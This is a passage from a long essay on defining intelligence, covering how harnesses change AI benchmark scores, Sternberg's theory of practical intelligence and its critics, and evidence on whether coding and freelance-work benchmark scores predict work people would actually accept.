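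This is a warning about comparing A and B by averaging over starting positions, because people brought up in different positions might not turn out the same. But Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons when the context and task are fixed. They would accept that A beats B in office and that B beats A out of it. They could also accept 42 to 17 as the result of one test, with weights somebody chose, as long as nobody called it a measure of general intelligence.

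Their own story gives some support to the ordinary way of talking. In a footnote they say that Wotto could learn to use bent twigs or the angle of the sun if he didn't have Alzheimer's. A healthy hiker in the same woods without a phone might find the car. The woods are the same, so the difference between her and Wotto lies in the hikers.

### One model, two scores

The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on surroundings. The benchmark is a set of simple games without instructions. The AI has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people.

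A model can't play these games without a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. The results below are for different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

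| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the games that both set-ups solved, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster.

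OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history got long, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large gap as well.

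Barack and Jaegle could fairly say that 62.7% and 99.9% are each a score for Astra with a particular harness, not for Astra alone. A defender of ability can reply that Astra could solve nearly all the games from the start, and that losing its train of thought hid this, as the fluff hides the fragility of the glass. The adapter let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning and didn't tell it how any game worked.

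So it makes sense to count a model's memory as part of the system when judging its intelligence. Oddly, Barack and Jaegle's rule might leave memory out, because OpenAI uses the same memory features for all kinds of work in its own products. But including memory is no reason to include customers, since both scores would be the same if nobody ever bought Astra.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score with the adapter shows what a model can do with tools its developer built for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other can be badly misleading, like comparing A in office with B out of office. According to The Next Web, many people made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the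 adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The Next Web's own coverage had made it too.

In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built small tools for each game. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize says these results measure the model and its tools together.

### Who earns the credit for a sale?

People often help customers put an AI system to use. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about spraying pesticides. If the farmers then adopt the system, some of the credit belongs to the engineers. They may have persuaded the farmers, but they may also have made the system more useful by connecting it to the right data, which is closer to giving Notto his notebook.

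We could estimate how much a system and its surroundings each contribute to uptake by changing one at a time. Suppose a supplier offers its bookkeeping system to 100 firms. With a sales team, 60 firms adopt it, and without one, 20 do. Among 100 similar firms, 55 adopt a rival system with the same team's help, and 15 do without it. The team adds 40 firms whichever system it sells, while the supplier's system attracts only five more than its rival, so most of the credit belongs to the sales team.

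The credit isn't always so easy to divide. If the team could get the rival system into only 25 firms, it would add ten firms for that system but 40 for the supplier's. Compared with the rival system's 15 firms without a team, the better system alone would add five and the team alone would add ten, but together they would add 45. The other 30 come from the combination, as the light comes from the battery, wire and socket together, and there is no natural way to divide them between the system and the team.

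A person sometimes deserves credit for the team as well. An author who finds an excellent literary agent has shown good judgment, and Stalin chose many of the officials who kept him in power. But the bookkeeping system didn't hire its sales team, so the team's success isn't evidence of the system's skill.

That would change if the supplier dismissed the team and let the system do the selling, including finding firms, answering their worries and agreeing the terms of a trial. If 50 firms signed up, compared with 20 when nobody was selling, the extra 30 would be good evidence that the system was skilled at gaining uptake. Some of them might have listened only because they trusted the supplier's name, so a stricter test would have the system sell under an unknown name.

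## In people, is practical effectiveness a separate ability?

If a bookkeeping system wins 30 extra firms by its own selling, its supplier may wonder whether skill at selling is separate from the reasoning the system shows on tests. Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people since the 1980s. Much of the argument concerns Robert Sternberg, an American psychologist who thinks ordinary intelligence tests miss a lot of what makes people effective.

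People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term "general intelligence", or *g*, for the ability that would explain this pattern. The ten-domain definition of AGI comes from the same tradition of testing. Sternberg accepts that the pattern holds for the problems people meet at school, but doubts that it extends to those they meet at work and at home.

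### Goals in one's own setting

*The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, given one's society and culture. People do this by making the most of their strengths and working around their weaknesses. They also adapt to their environment, shape it or choose another. A bookkeeper who keeps failing to reach the restaurant owner's brother could adapt by ringing him in the evening, or shape her environment by persuading the owner to have every supplier write to one address. If neither worked, she could choose another environment by finding a better-organized client.

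In Sternberg's theory, people need creative ability to have ideas, analytical ability to judge them, and practical ability "to implement one's ideas and to convince others of their worth". Skill at getting ideas adopted is therefore part of intelligence by definition, as it is under the second position. But Legg and Hutter ask how well an agent would do across a huge range of environments, while Sternberg asks how well a person pursues her own goals in her own life. A farmer could be highly intelligent in Sternberg's sense and still be very bad at office work.

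In 2005 Sternberg also expected an intelligent person to have moved a substantial distance towards her goals, so his definition depended partly on actual success. The mathematician whom no university would hire might not meet it. The definition in Sternberg (2019), *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence*, is less strict, because it requires people to achieve their goals only "to the extent possible".

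### Tests of unspoken know-how

Sternberg measures practical ability mainly through tacit knowledge, the know-how that a job requires but that nobody teaches and people often can't put into words. Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), in *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, a report for the US Army, explain why ordinary tests might miss practical ability. In a typical academic problem, somebody else has stated the question, all the information is there, and only one answer is right. Practical problems tend to be vague, and every solution has drawbacks. They also tend to be incomplete, as the restaurant's accounts turned out to be when nine invoices were missing.

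To write a test, the researchers collect incidents that taught people something about their job and list possible responses to each. Test-takers rate the responses, and the researchers compare these ratings with a standard, which often comes from experts in the job.

In a sample question for army officers, you command a company, and your superior takes out his anger on whoever brings him bad news. You want a good professional relationship with him. You rate eight responses from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). The responses include talking to him about his behaviour, asking the sergeant major to influence him, bringing a solution whenever you bring a problem, and telling him as little as possible.

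Sternberg describes a question for salespeople about how to sell a cheap photocopier that has piled up in the showroom. He also describes a test in which the salesperson phones an examiner posing as a customer and tries to sell advertising space while the examiner raises objections. This is nearly a direct test of skill at gaining uptake. No real advertising is for sale, so the score can't depend on whether the customer could afford it.

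The written questions are less direct, because someone may know that it's best to bring a solution and still panic in the commander's office. Using experts as the standard also rewards people for agreeing with those who have already succeeded, whether or not the experts are right.

### What the scores go with

Hedlund and colleagues review about 15 years of results. Higher tacit-knowledge scores went with higher pay among managers, better ratings among bank managers and military leaders, more sales among salespeople, and more publications and citations among academic psychologists. In a study of business executives, the scores explained 32% of the variation in results on a management simulation, beyond what an IQ test explained. Among military leaders, the extra share was only 4 to 6%.

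Most of the studies found no significant correlation between tacit-knowledge scores and intelligence tests. Exceptions included correlations of 0.25 among some military leaders and, on a similar practical test, among undergraduates. These correlations are modest, but Sternberg, who co-wrote the review that mentions them, later stated without qualification that tacit-knowledge scores do not correlate with conventional intelligence scores.

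In one study in Kenya, the correlation was even negative. Sternberg's team tested 85 village children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used about once a week on themselves and others. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on vocabulary tests, and their knowledge didn't correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers suggest that families who expected their children to farm taught them local knowledge instead of encouraging schoolwork. If so, the negative correlation reflects how children spent their time and is weak evidence about whether learning herbs and learning words require different abilities. The lack of correlation with abstract reasoning is better evidence for Sternberg's view, although a study of 85 children could easily miss a weak correlation.

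It also isn't obvious that know-how is an ability. Chollet would call it a skill and ask how efficiently the person had acquired it. Sternberg answers that people learn very different amounts from the same experience. In two of the studies that Hedlund and colleagues review, people who had spent longer in a job or organisation scored lower, while those of higher rank scored higher. Perhaps quick learners get promoted, but promotion may also put people where they can pick up more of the unwritten rules.

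### Gottfredson's objections

The best-known attack came from Linda Gottfredson, an American researcher on intelligence and employment. *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (Gottfredson, 2003) examined the claim that people have a general practical ability that is separate from *g* and predicts success at least as well. She concluded that the evidence "collapses" on close examination. It came from a few studies, most of them poorly documented, in just five occupations. She argued that results from so few jobs could not show that practical ability is as general as *g*. She also accused Sternberg and his colleagues of reporting results selectively and ignoring a lot of contrary evidence.

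Who is tested matters as much as the number of studies. Reports had found the tacit-knowledge test for managers unrelated to general intelligence, but *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* notes that this may be because the sample consisted of Yale undergraduates. Yale selects its students partly on test scores, so they differ much less in intelligence than people in general do. This is called range restriction, and it weakens correlations. If intelligence and tacit knowledge had a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, the correlation would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose intelligence scores were half as spread out. A study of 50 such students would then find no statistically significant correlation about half the time.

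In the same debate, Brody (2003) compared a standard test of abstract reasoning with a broader test of Sternberg's that has analytical, creative and practical parts. Random error in test scores weakens correlations, so he estimated what the correlations would be if both tests were perfectly consistent. The estimates were 0.69 for the analytical part, 0.73 for the creative part and 0.44 for the practical part. The practical part is the most distinct of the three, but it's still clearly related to ordinary intelligence.

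Gottfredson also thought the theory impossible to refute. Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, summarises her objection as being that practical intelligence has to be specific to a context and also apply across contexts. This objection seems too harsh. People with a gift for languages might learn French or Finnish, and people with a gift for working out how a workplace runs might learn equally different things in a bank and a barracks. We could test this by following people through several unrelated jobs to see whether the same people learn the unwritten rules quickly each time. Sternberg has a little evidence of this kind, since scores on his tests for academics and for managers correlated at about 0.5.

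Gottfredson (2003), in a separate chapter on *g* and jobs, explains practical success without assuming a second ability. She argues that we can rank tasks by how much they depend on *g*, just as we can rank people by how much *g* they have. A bookkeeper who copes well with missing invoices may simply be using her general intelligence on a complicated job.

Sternberg replied in the same issue of *Intelligence*, defending the research programme that included the studies of tacit knowledge. His 2005 article describes other studies from that programme. A study of 326 American high-school students found three uncorrelated factors for analytical, creative and practical ability. In a larger study of 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain, a model with three related abilities fitted the scores better than one with a single general ability.

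This partly answers the complaint that there were too few studies, but it is weaker evidence that practical ability is independent. Sternberg himself says the factors in the first study were uncorrelated because the test included essays, and that the multiple-choice parts correlated substantially with each other. A student who writes well might therefore look practical on an essay test but not on a multiple-choice one. In the larger study, which used only multiple choice, the best model allowed the three abilities to correlate.

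### Judgment tests from other researchers

Tacit-knowledge tests are a kind of situational judgment test, in which people read about a problem at work and answer questions about possible responses. Employers have used situational judgment tests for decades, so there is plenty of evidence from researchers with no stake in Sternberg's theory. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled the results of many studies and estimated a correlation of 0.26 between scores on these tests and job performance. The correlation with cognitive ability was 0.35 when people were asked which response was best, and 0.19 when they were asked what they would do.

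Judgment about work overlaps with general intelligence but is not the same thing. McDaniel and colleagues found that situational judgment tests only slightly improved predictions of job performance based on intelligence and personality. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), a report on testing military recruits, notes that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they duplicate cognitive measures. It adds that newer situational judgment tests often target interpersonal skills instead.

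### How far intelligence tests predict success

Sternberg has often pointed to what IQ leaves unexplained. *Testing Common-Sense* (Sternberg et al., 1995) states that, even on generous estimates, intelligence scores do not account for about three quarters of the differences in real-world performance. This figure comes from squaring the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation.

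Later research on success in life has produced similar results. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis pooled studies that tested people's intelligence and then followed them for years. The table gives his results from the best studies, followed by two estimates for job performance.

| What intelligence scores predict | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% |
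| Occupational level | 0.45 | 20% |
| Income | 0.23 | 5% |
| Job performance, older estimate | 0.51 | 26% |
| Job performance, Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% |

Intelligence scores predict income much less well than they predict education, which fits Patel's remark about IQ and pay. Strenze also found that intelligence was not an overwhelmingly better predictor of success than school grades or parents' social position.

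The older estimate for job performance comes from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. If an employer hires people using an intelligence test, the workers' scores are bunched together, like those of the Yale students, and the correlation with performance shrinks. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to estimate how well the test would work among all applicants. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the older estimate was too high because earlier researchers had overcorrected for this effect, called range restriction.

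Sackett and colleagues accept this where employers used the test to hire. But in most studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and had been hired without the test. Those workers' scores may be almost as varied as the applicants' scores were, so there is little to correct. Earlier researchers had nonetheless applied the same large correction to all the studies. In the Yale example, raising 0.28 to 0.5 gives the right figure if selection has halved the spread of scores, but nearly doubles an already correct figure if selection hasn't changed the spread.

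In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that some correction is still necessary because employers may have chosen workers using other criteria that correlate with intelligence, such as education.

Even the lower estimate doesn't show that practical intelligence explains the other 90%. Effort, health, luck, a helpful manager and errors in measuring performance also make a difference. Hunt (2011) points out that supervisors' ratings are unreliable unless the raters have training and agree on what to rate, while objective measures usually cover only part of a job. The retailer Costco, for example, counts how many checkouts each clerk handles per hour but doesn't directly measure how customers react to the clerk's manner, so a study that used its figures could easily miss any benefit of charm.

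### Finding the good team players

Researchers can measure social skill by its effect on other people's results. Ben Weidmann and David Deming did this in an experiment, *Team Players* (2021). They tested 255 people on intelligence, personality and the skills needed for the group tasks, then repeatedly assigned the participants at random to different teams of three.

The researchers could predict each team's score from its members' individual scores. Suppose Ana's first team is predicted to score 60 points and scores 66. The difference might be due to her team-mates or to luck. But if her next teams also beat their predictions with different members, Ana is probably contributing something that the individual tests missed. Random assignment matters because in an ordinary office she might have picked good colleagues or got the easier projects.

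Some people consistently made their teams perform better than predicted. Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure raised the team's score by about 0.13 standard deviations, a small but useful amount. IQ, personality, education and gender didn't predict who these people were, but a test of reading emotions did. In this test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. When Weidmann and Deming combined the emotion test and the effect on teams into one measure of social skill, it improved team performance about as much as IQ did. They also found some signs that good team players got their team-mates to try harder.

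This is better evidence for a separate practical ability than most of Sternberg's, because it measures what people cause instead of how they rate possible responses. It's also narrower, because the teams did short tasks in a laboratory and everyone had already agreed to take part. Ana didn't have to persuade a suspicious insurer or get a reply from a busy fish supplier.

### Separate from intelligence, or a separate part of it?

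A supporter of the first position can accept all of these results and say that Ana has ordinary intelligence and excellent social skills. Sternberg would say that her social skills are part of her intelligence. They could agree about which people would improve a team, and by how much, and still disagree about what "intelligence" includes.

Scott Alexander's reason for using one word for many mental abilities was that they correlate. By that standard, the more independent practical ability is from the others, the weaker Sternberg's case for calling it intelligence. He needs a different reason to include it, and his definition provides one, because it counts abilities on the grounds that they help people reach their goals. But if someone rejects that definition, showing that a test of tacit knowledge predicts sales gives them no reason to change their mind.

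### Why AI systems may not follow the human pattern

The correlations between abilities may be different among AI systems than among people. People have similar brains and, in many countries, spend years studying the same range of subjects. Sternberg thinks this schooling may help create the general factor that psychologists find, and that the factor might not appear where children learn a single trade from an early age. AI systems have much less in common with people than Kenyan villagers have with Yale students. Developers can also give an AI system a lot of training in mathematics and none in dealing with suppliers, so the two abilities need not improve together.

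We could look for a general factor among AI systems directly. *Defining Intelligence* describes AGI as a reflection of what AI systems' performances on different tasks have in common, by analogy with *g* in people. It concludes that current evidence supports talk of artificial "achievement and expertise" more than of artificial intelligence. But the result would depend heavily on which systems we included. If the sample contains both GPT-2 and GPT-5, scores on almost all tasks will rise together, because GPT-5 is years newer and had far more training. That wouldn't tell us whether, of two current models, the one that is better at mathematics is also better at bookkeeping.

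Correlations also can't show how much an ability matters if everyone in the sample has it. An accounting exam can be a sensible way to choose among applicants for a trainee bookkeeping job without testing whether they can remember what a client told them yesterday, because practically all of them can. The exam is a riskier way to choose an AI system, because a model like GPT-5 can do very well at mathematics without being able to store new memories.

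## Do task scores predict usable work?

Choosing an AI system by its benchmark scores makes sense only if systems that score well also produce work that people would accept. Researchers can check this by comparing the benchmark's score for a piece of work with the judgment of someone who would have to use it. Programming is a good place to start because computers can score code automatically and software projects already have people who reject bad code.

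### Code that passes its tests

Anyone who wants to change an open-source program can submit a pull request, a proposed set of edits. The project's maintainers read it and decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, takes 500 real problems from 12 such projects. An AI agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and writes edits to fix it. Automated tests then check whether the program behaves as it should. The agent gets the point if all the tests pass, even if no maintainer would want the code.

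METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, compared the two standards on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's researchers then read 15 of the model's submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

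METR then ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI submissions, most of which had passed the tests. Five models wrote them, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the submissions they saw, but not which ones. A maintainer who disliked AI therefore couldn't simply reject everything it had written, although the style may sometimes have given it away.

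Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 human edits that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

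METR also estimated how long a task each model could handle, measured by the time a person needs for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on a 50-minute task when judged by automated tests, but only on an 8-minute task when judged by maintainers. METR warns that the exact figures are unstable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate what the model could do.

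Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke another part of the program. Other submissions worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't satisfy a maintainer, because each had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

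Automated tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check a particular change, so a different but correct solution can fail them. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct code. METR's maintainers found this fault in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it, but METR hadn't chosen those problems at random. A model's benchmark score can therefore understate its ability to fix problems even while it overstates how much of its code a project would want.

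### Work that a client would accept

Most work doesn't come with automated tests. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertising a tree-care company.

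An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, then hands in finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that meet this standard.

The best agent in October 2025 managed six of the 240 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results as of July 2026:

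| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at launch (Manus, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts the early failures by type. About 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. Another 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design differed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

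Work that fails this standard can still be useful. A freelancer might turn an AI's mediocre floor plan into a good one in half the usual time, but the automation rate counts that plan as a failure. People seem to use AI this way. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of the digital freelancers surveyed said they had been asked to fix or finish AI-produced work.

Models do much better on OpenAI's own benchmark of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. Other experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, did at least as well as the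 human 47.6% of the time. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model reached about 74%.

In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals about half the time on GDPval and one time in forty on Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, although people judged the work on both. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own benchmark includes many design, video and architecture projects, where an agent has to use specialist software and notice when something looks wrong.

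The two benchmarks also measure different things. In GDPval, a report that is slightly worse than the expert's loses, even if the client would have been happy with it. Presentation may also sway the expert graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) noted that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. This may be because plain-text files have no layout to impress graders, though the model may also have been better at spreadsheets and slides.

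Neither benchmark would include the restaurant's missing invoices. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client, and made sure the brief and files contained enough to do the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

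Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that could open and inspect the files. Its developers adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch this, and AI systems are still weak at using 3D software. As models get better at making work look right, a judge with the same weaknesses may overrate them even more.

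### Being faster and feeling faster

Using AI can take more time than it saves, even when people accept the work. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

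In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) contrasts this result with the rapid gains on benchmarks and argues that we have to look at what each measurement rewards. METR's small study of 18 tasks from the same trial offers part of an explanation. The researchers estimated that the agent's submissions, including those that failed the tests, would take an average of 42 minutes to fix, compared with 78 minutes to do a task by hand. A developer who spent more than the 36-minute difference writing instructions, waiting and reading the agent's code would have finished sooner without AI. The estimates were rough, though, and developers in the trial mostly used AI as an assistant instead of leaving it to work alone.

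METR started a second trial in August 2025, when the tools were better. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no speed-up.

The true speed-up may well have been larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held back some tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI probably helps most. Many developers also now run several agents at once. If four agents each work for an hour in parallel, the developer hasn't spent four hours, so time per task is no longer a good measure of the time AI saves. The 2025 slowdown was real for tools from early 2025, but it isn't evidence that AI slows developers down now.

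Writing code faster doesn't necessarily bring more finished software either. MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

These figures could fit together if coding is only part of making a release. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them coding. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and changes nothing else, those 36 hours shrink to 13. The release then takes 77 hours, so the same team can make 30% more releases. The other 64 hours are spent on work like deciding what to build and checking that it works. AI would have a larger effect if it took over this work too, but it may not be able to, or people may not have asked it to. The release figures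 also can't rule out that the extra code is less valuable than the old code.

Research has a similar division between engineering and the rest of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. But on a test of whether they could run experiments, these agents would have scored highly with work that the original authors rejected.

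### Twenty steps in a row

A system can be good at every part of a job and still usually fail to finish it correctly. Suppose closing a restaurant's books takes 20 steps, and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The system's score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by four percentage points, but the restaurant would get more than twice as many correct sets of accounts.

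This calculation assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real mistakes often occur together. If the system handles 95 restaurants out of 100 perfectly and gets everything wrong at the other five, it is right 95% of the time on each step, but it closes the books correctly for 95% of restaurants instead of 36%. The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes the mistakes. If the system caught and fixed half of its errors as it went along, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time, and all 20 would succeed about 60% of the time.

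An average score also doesn't show which tasks a system can do. Suppose two systems each get 50% on a bookkeeping test, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on every task. A firm can give the first system the half it is good at, but has to check everything the second one does. Requiring a system to succeed every time can lower its score a lot, as it did on APEX-Accounting.

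*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, splits reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result when the task is repeated. Robustness means coping with small changes, such as a reworded request or an invoice in an unfamiliar format. Predictability means that people can tell when the system is likely to fail, for example because it is less confident. Safety depends on how much harm its failures do; misfiling a receipt is much less serious than deleting the ledger. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models released since February 2026 may do better.

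The results on freelance projects suggest that most failures probably come from missing abilities, not from mistakes that accumulate over many steps. Projects that take people longer tend to have more steps, so if accumulated mistakes were the main cause, models should usually do worse on them. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

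### Higher scores and more usable work

There is also good evidence that better models produce more usable work. The best automation rate on freelance projects rose about sixfold in under a year, which is hard to explain if AI developers are only getting better at raising test scores. The private set of projects also makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

However, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, some of the rise came from a better set-up. For the newest models, the Center for AI Safety provided a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit, $30 per project at launch, rose to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. But Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages as Fable 5 and completed only about half as many projects, so the model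 itself probably made a large difference. Fable 5's larger budget may exaggerate that difference somewhat, although the center chose both limits so that agents wouldn't reach them on many projects.

The maintainers' reviews support the same conclusion. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many submissions that would have failed the tests began to pass them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved the quality. METR estimated that acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counted only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points and could easily have been chance.

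A newer model isn't always more useful, though. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested them on its own version of GDPval. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of comparisons between the two. Yet Astra did better than Sol on a benchmark of business workflows and on one of reasoning over professional documents. Astra used only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

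If so, Astra may have had the ability to do better work but tended not to use it. The blogger thezvi, a regular user, reached a similar verdict on a later version in *AI #197*, judging that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had gone backwards on "many forms of usefulness". Thezvi mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

Scores seem to predict which of two models will do more usable work better than they predict how much of that work will be usable. Even the AI judge that scored too generously ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. An accounting firm could reasonably use benchmark results to choose which systems to try, but it shouldn't expect a system that scores 90% to do 90% of its bookkeeping.

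### Is the definition too narrow, or are the tests?

Someone who wants to widen the definition of intelligence can cite all of these gaps, but they don't all have the same cause. We can often find a gap's cause by changing one thing and rerunning the task.

| Cause of the gap | How to recognise it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The system keeps failing with all the information and several tries | A wider definition, if the current one leaves that ability out |
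| Missing context | The system succeeds once someone supplies the information | A wider definition only if the system could have found the information itself |
| Inconsistent performance | The system succeeds on some tries and fails on others | Tests that repeat each task |
| Scoring faults | A careful expert disagrees with the mark | Better scoring |

Scoring errors don't support a wider definition of intelligence, because they distort the measurement of an ability the benchmark was already meant to measure. A model is better than its score suggests if a test rejects its correct code, and worse if a judge mistakes a fake bathroom for a real one.

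A definition of intelligence can also account for inconsistency without being widened. Legg and Hutter's formula already uses the reward an agent can expect on average, so an agent that fails half the time gets less credit than one that always succeeds. A stricter definition could demand success every time, which would raise the standard for the listed abilities without adding new ones.

Missing context is harder to classify. Even a very intelligent system can't read an invoice that nobody has sent it, but the uninsured system asked for the missing invoices and the one that passed the test didn't. Benchmarks that supply every document can't measure this difference. They would need tasks that leave out some information and give the system someone to ask for it.

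Missing ability seems to explain much of the agents' failure on freelance projects, because the brief and files contained what they needed. But such failures support a wider definition of intelligence only if the existing one leaves out the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues already include visual processing, so a system that can't tell that the engagement ring it designed looks wrong scores lower under their definition.

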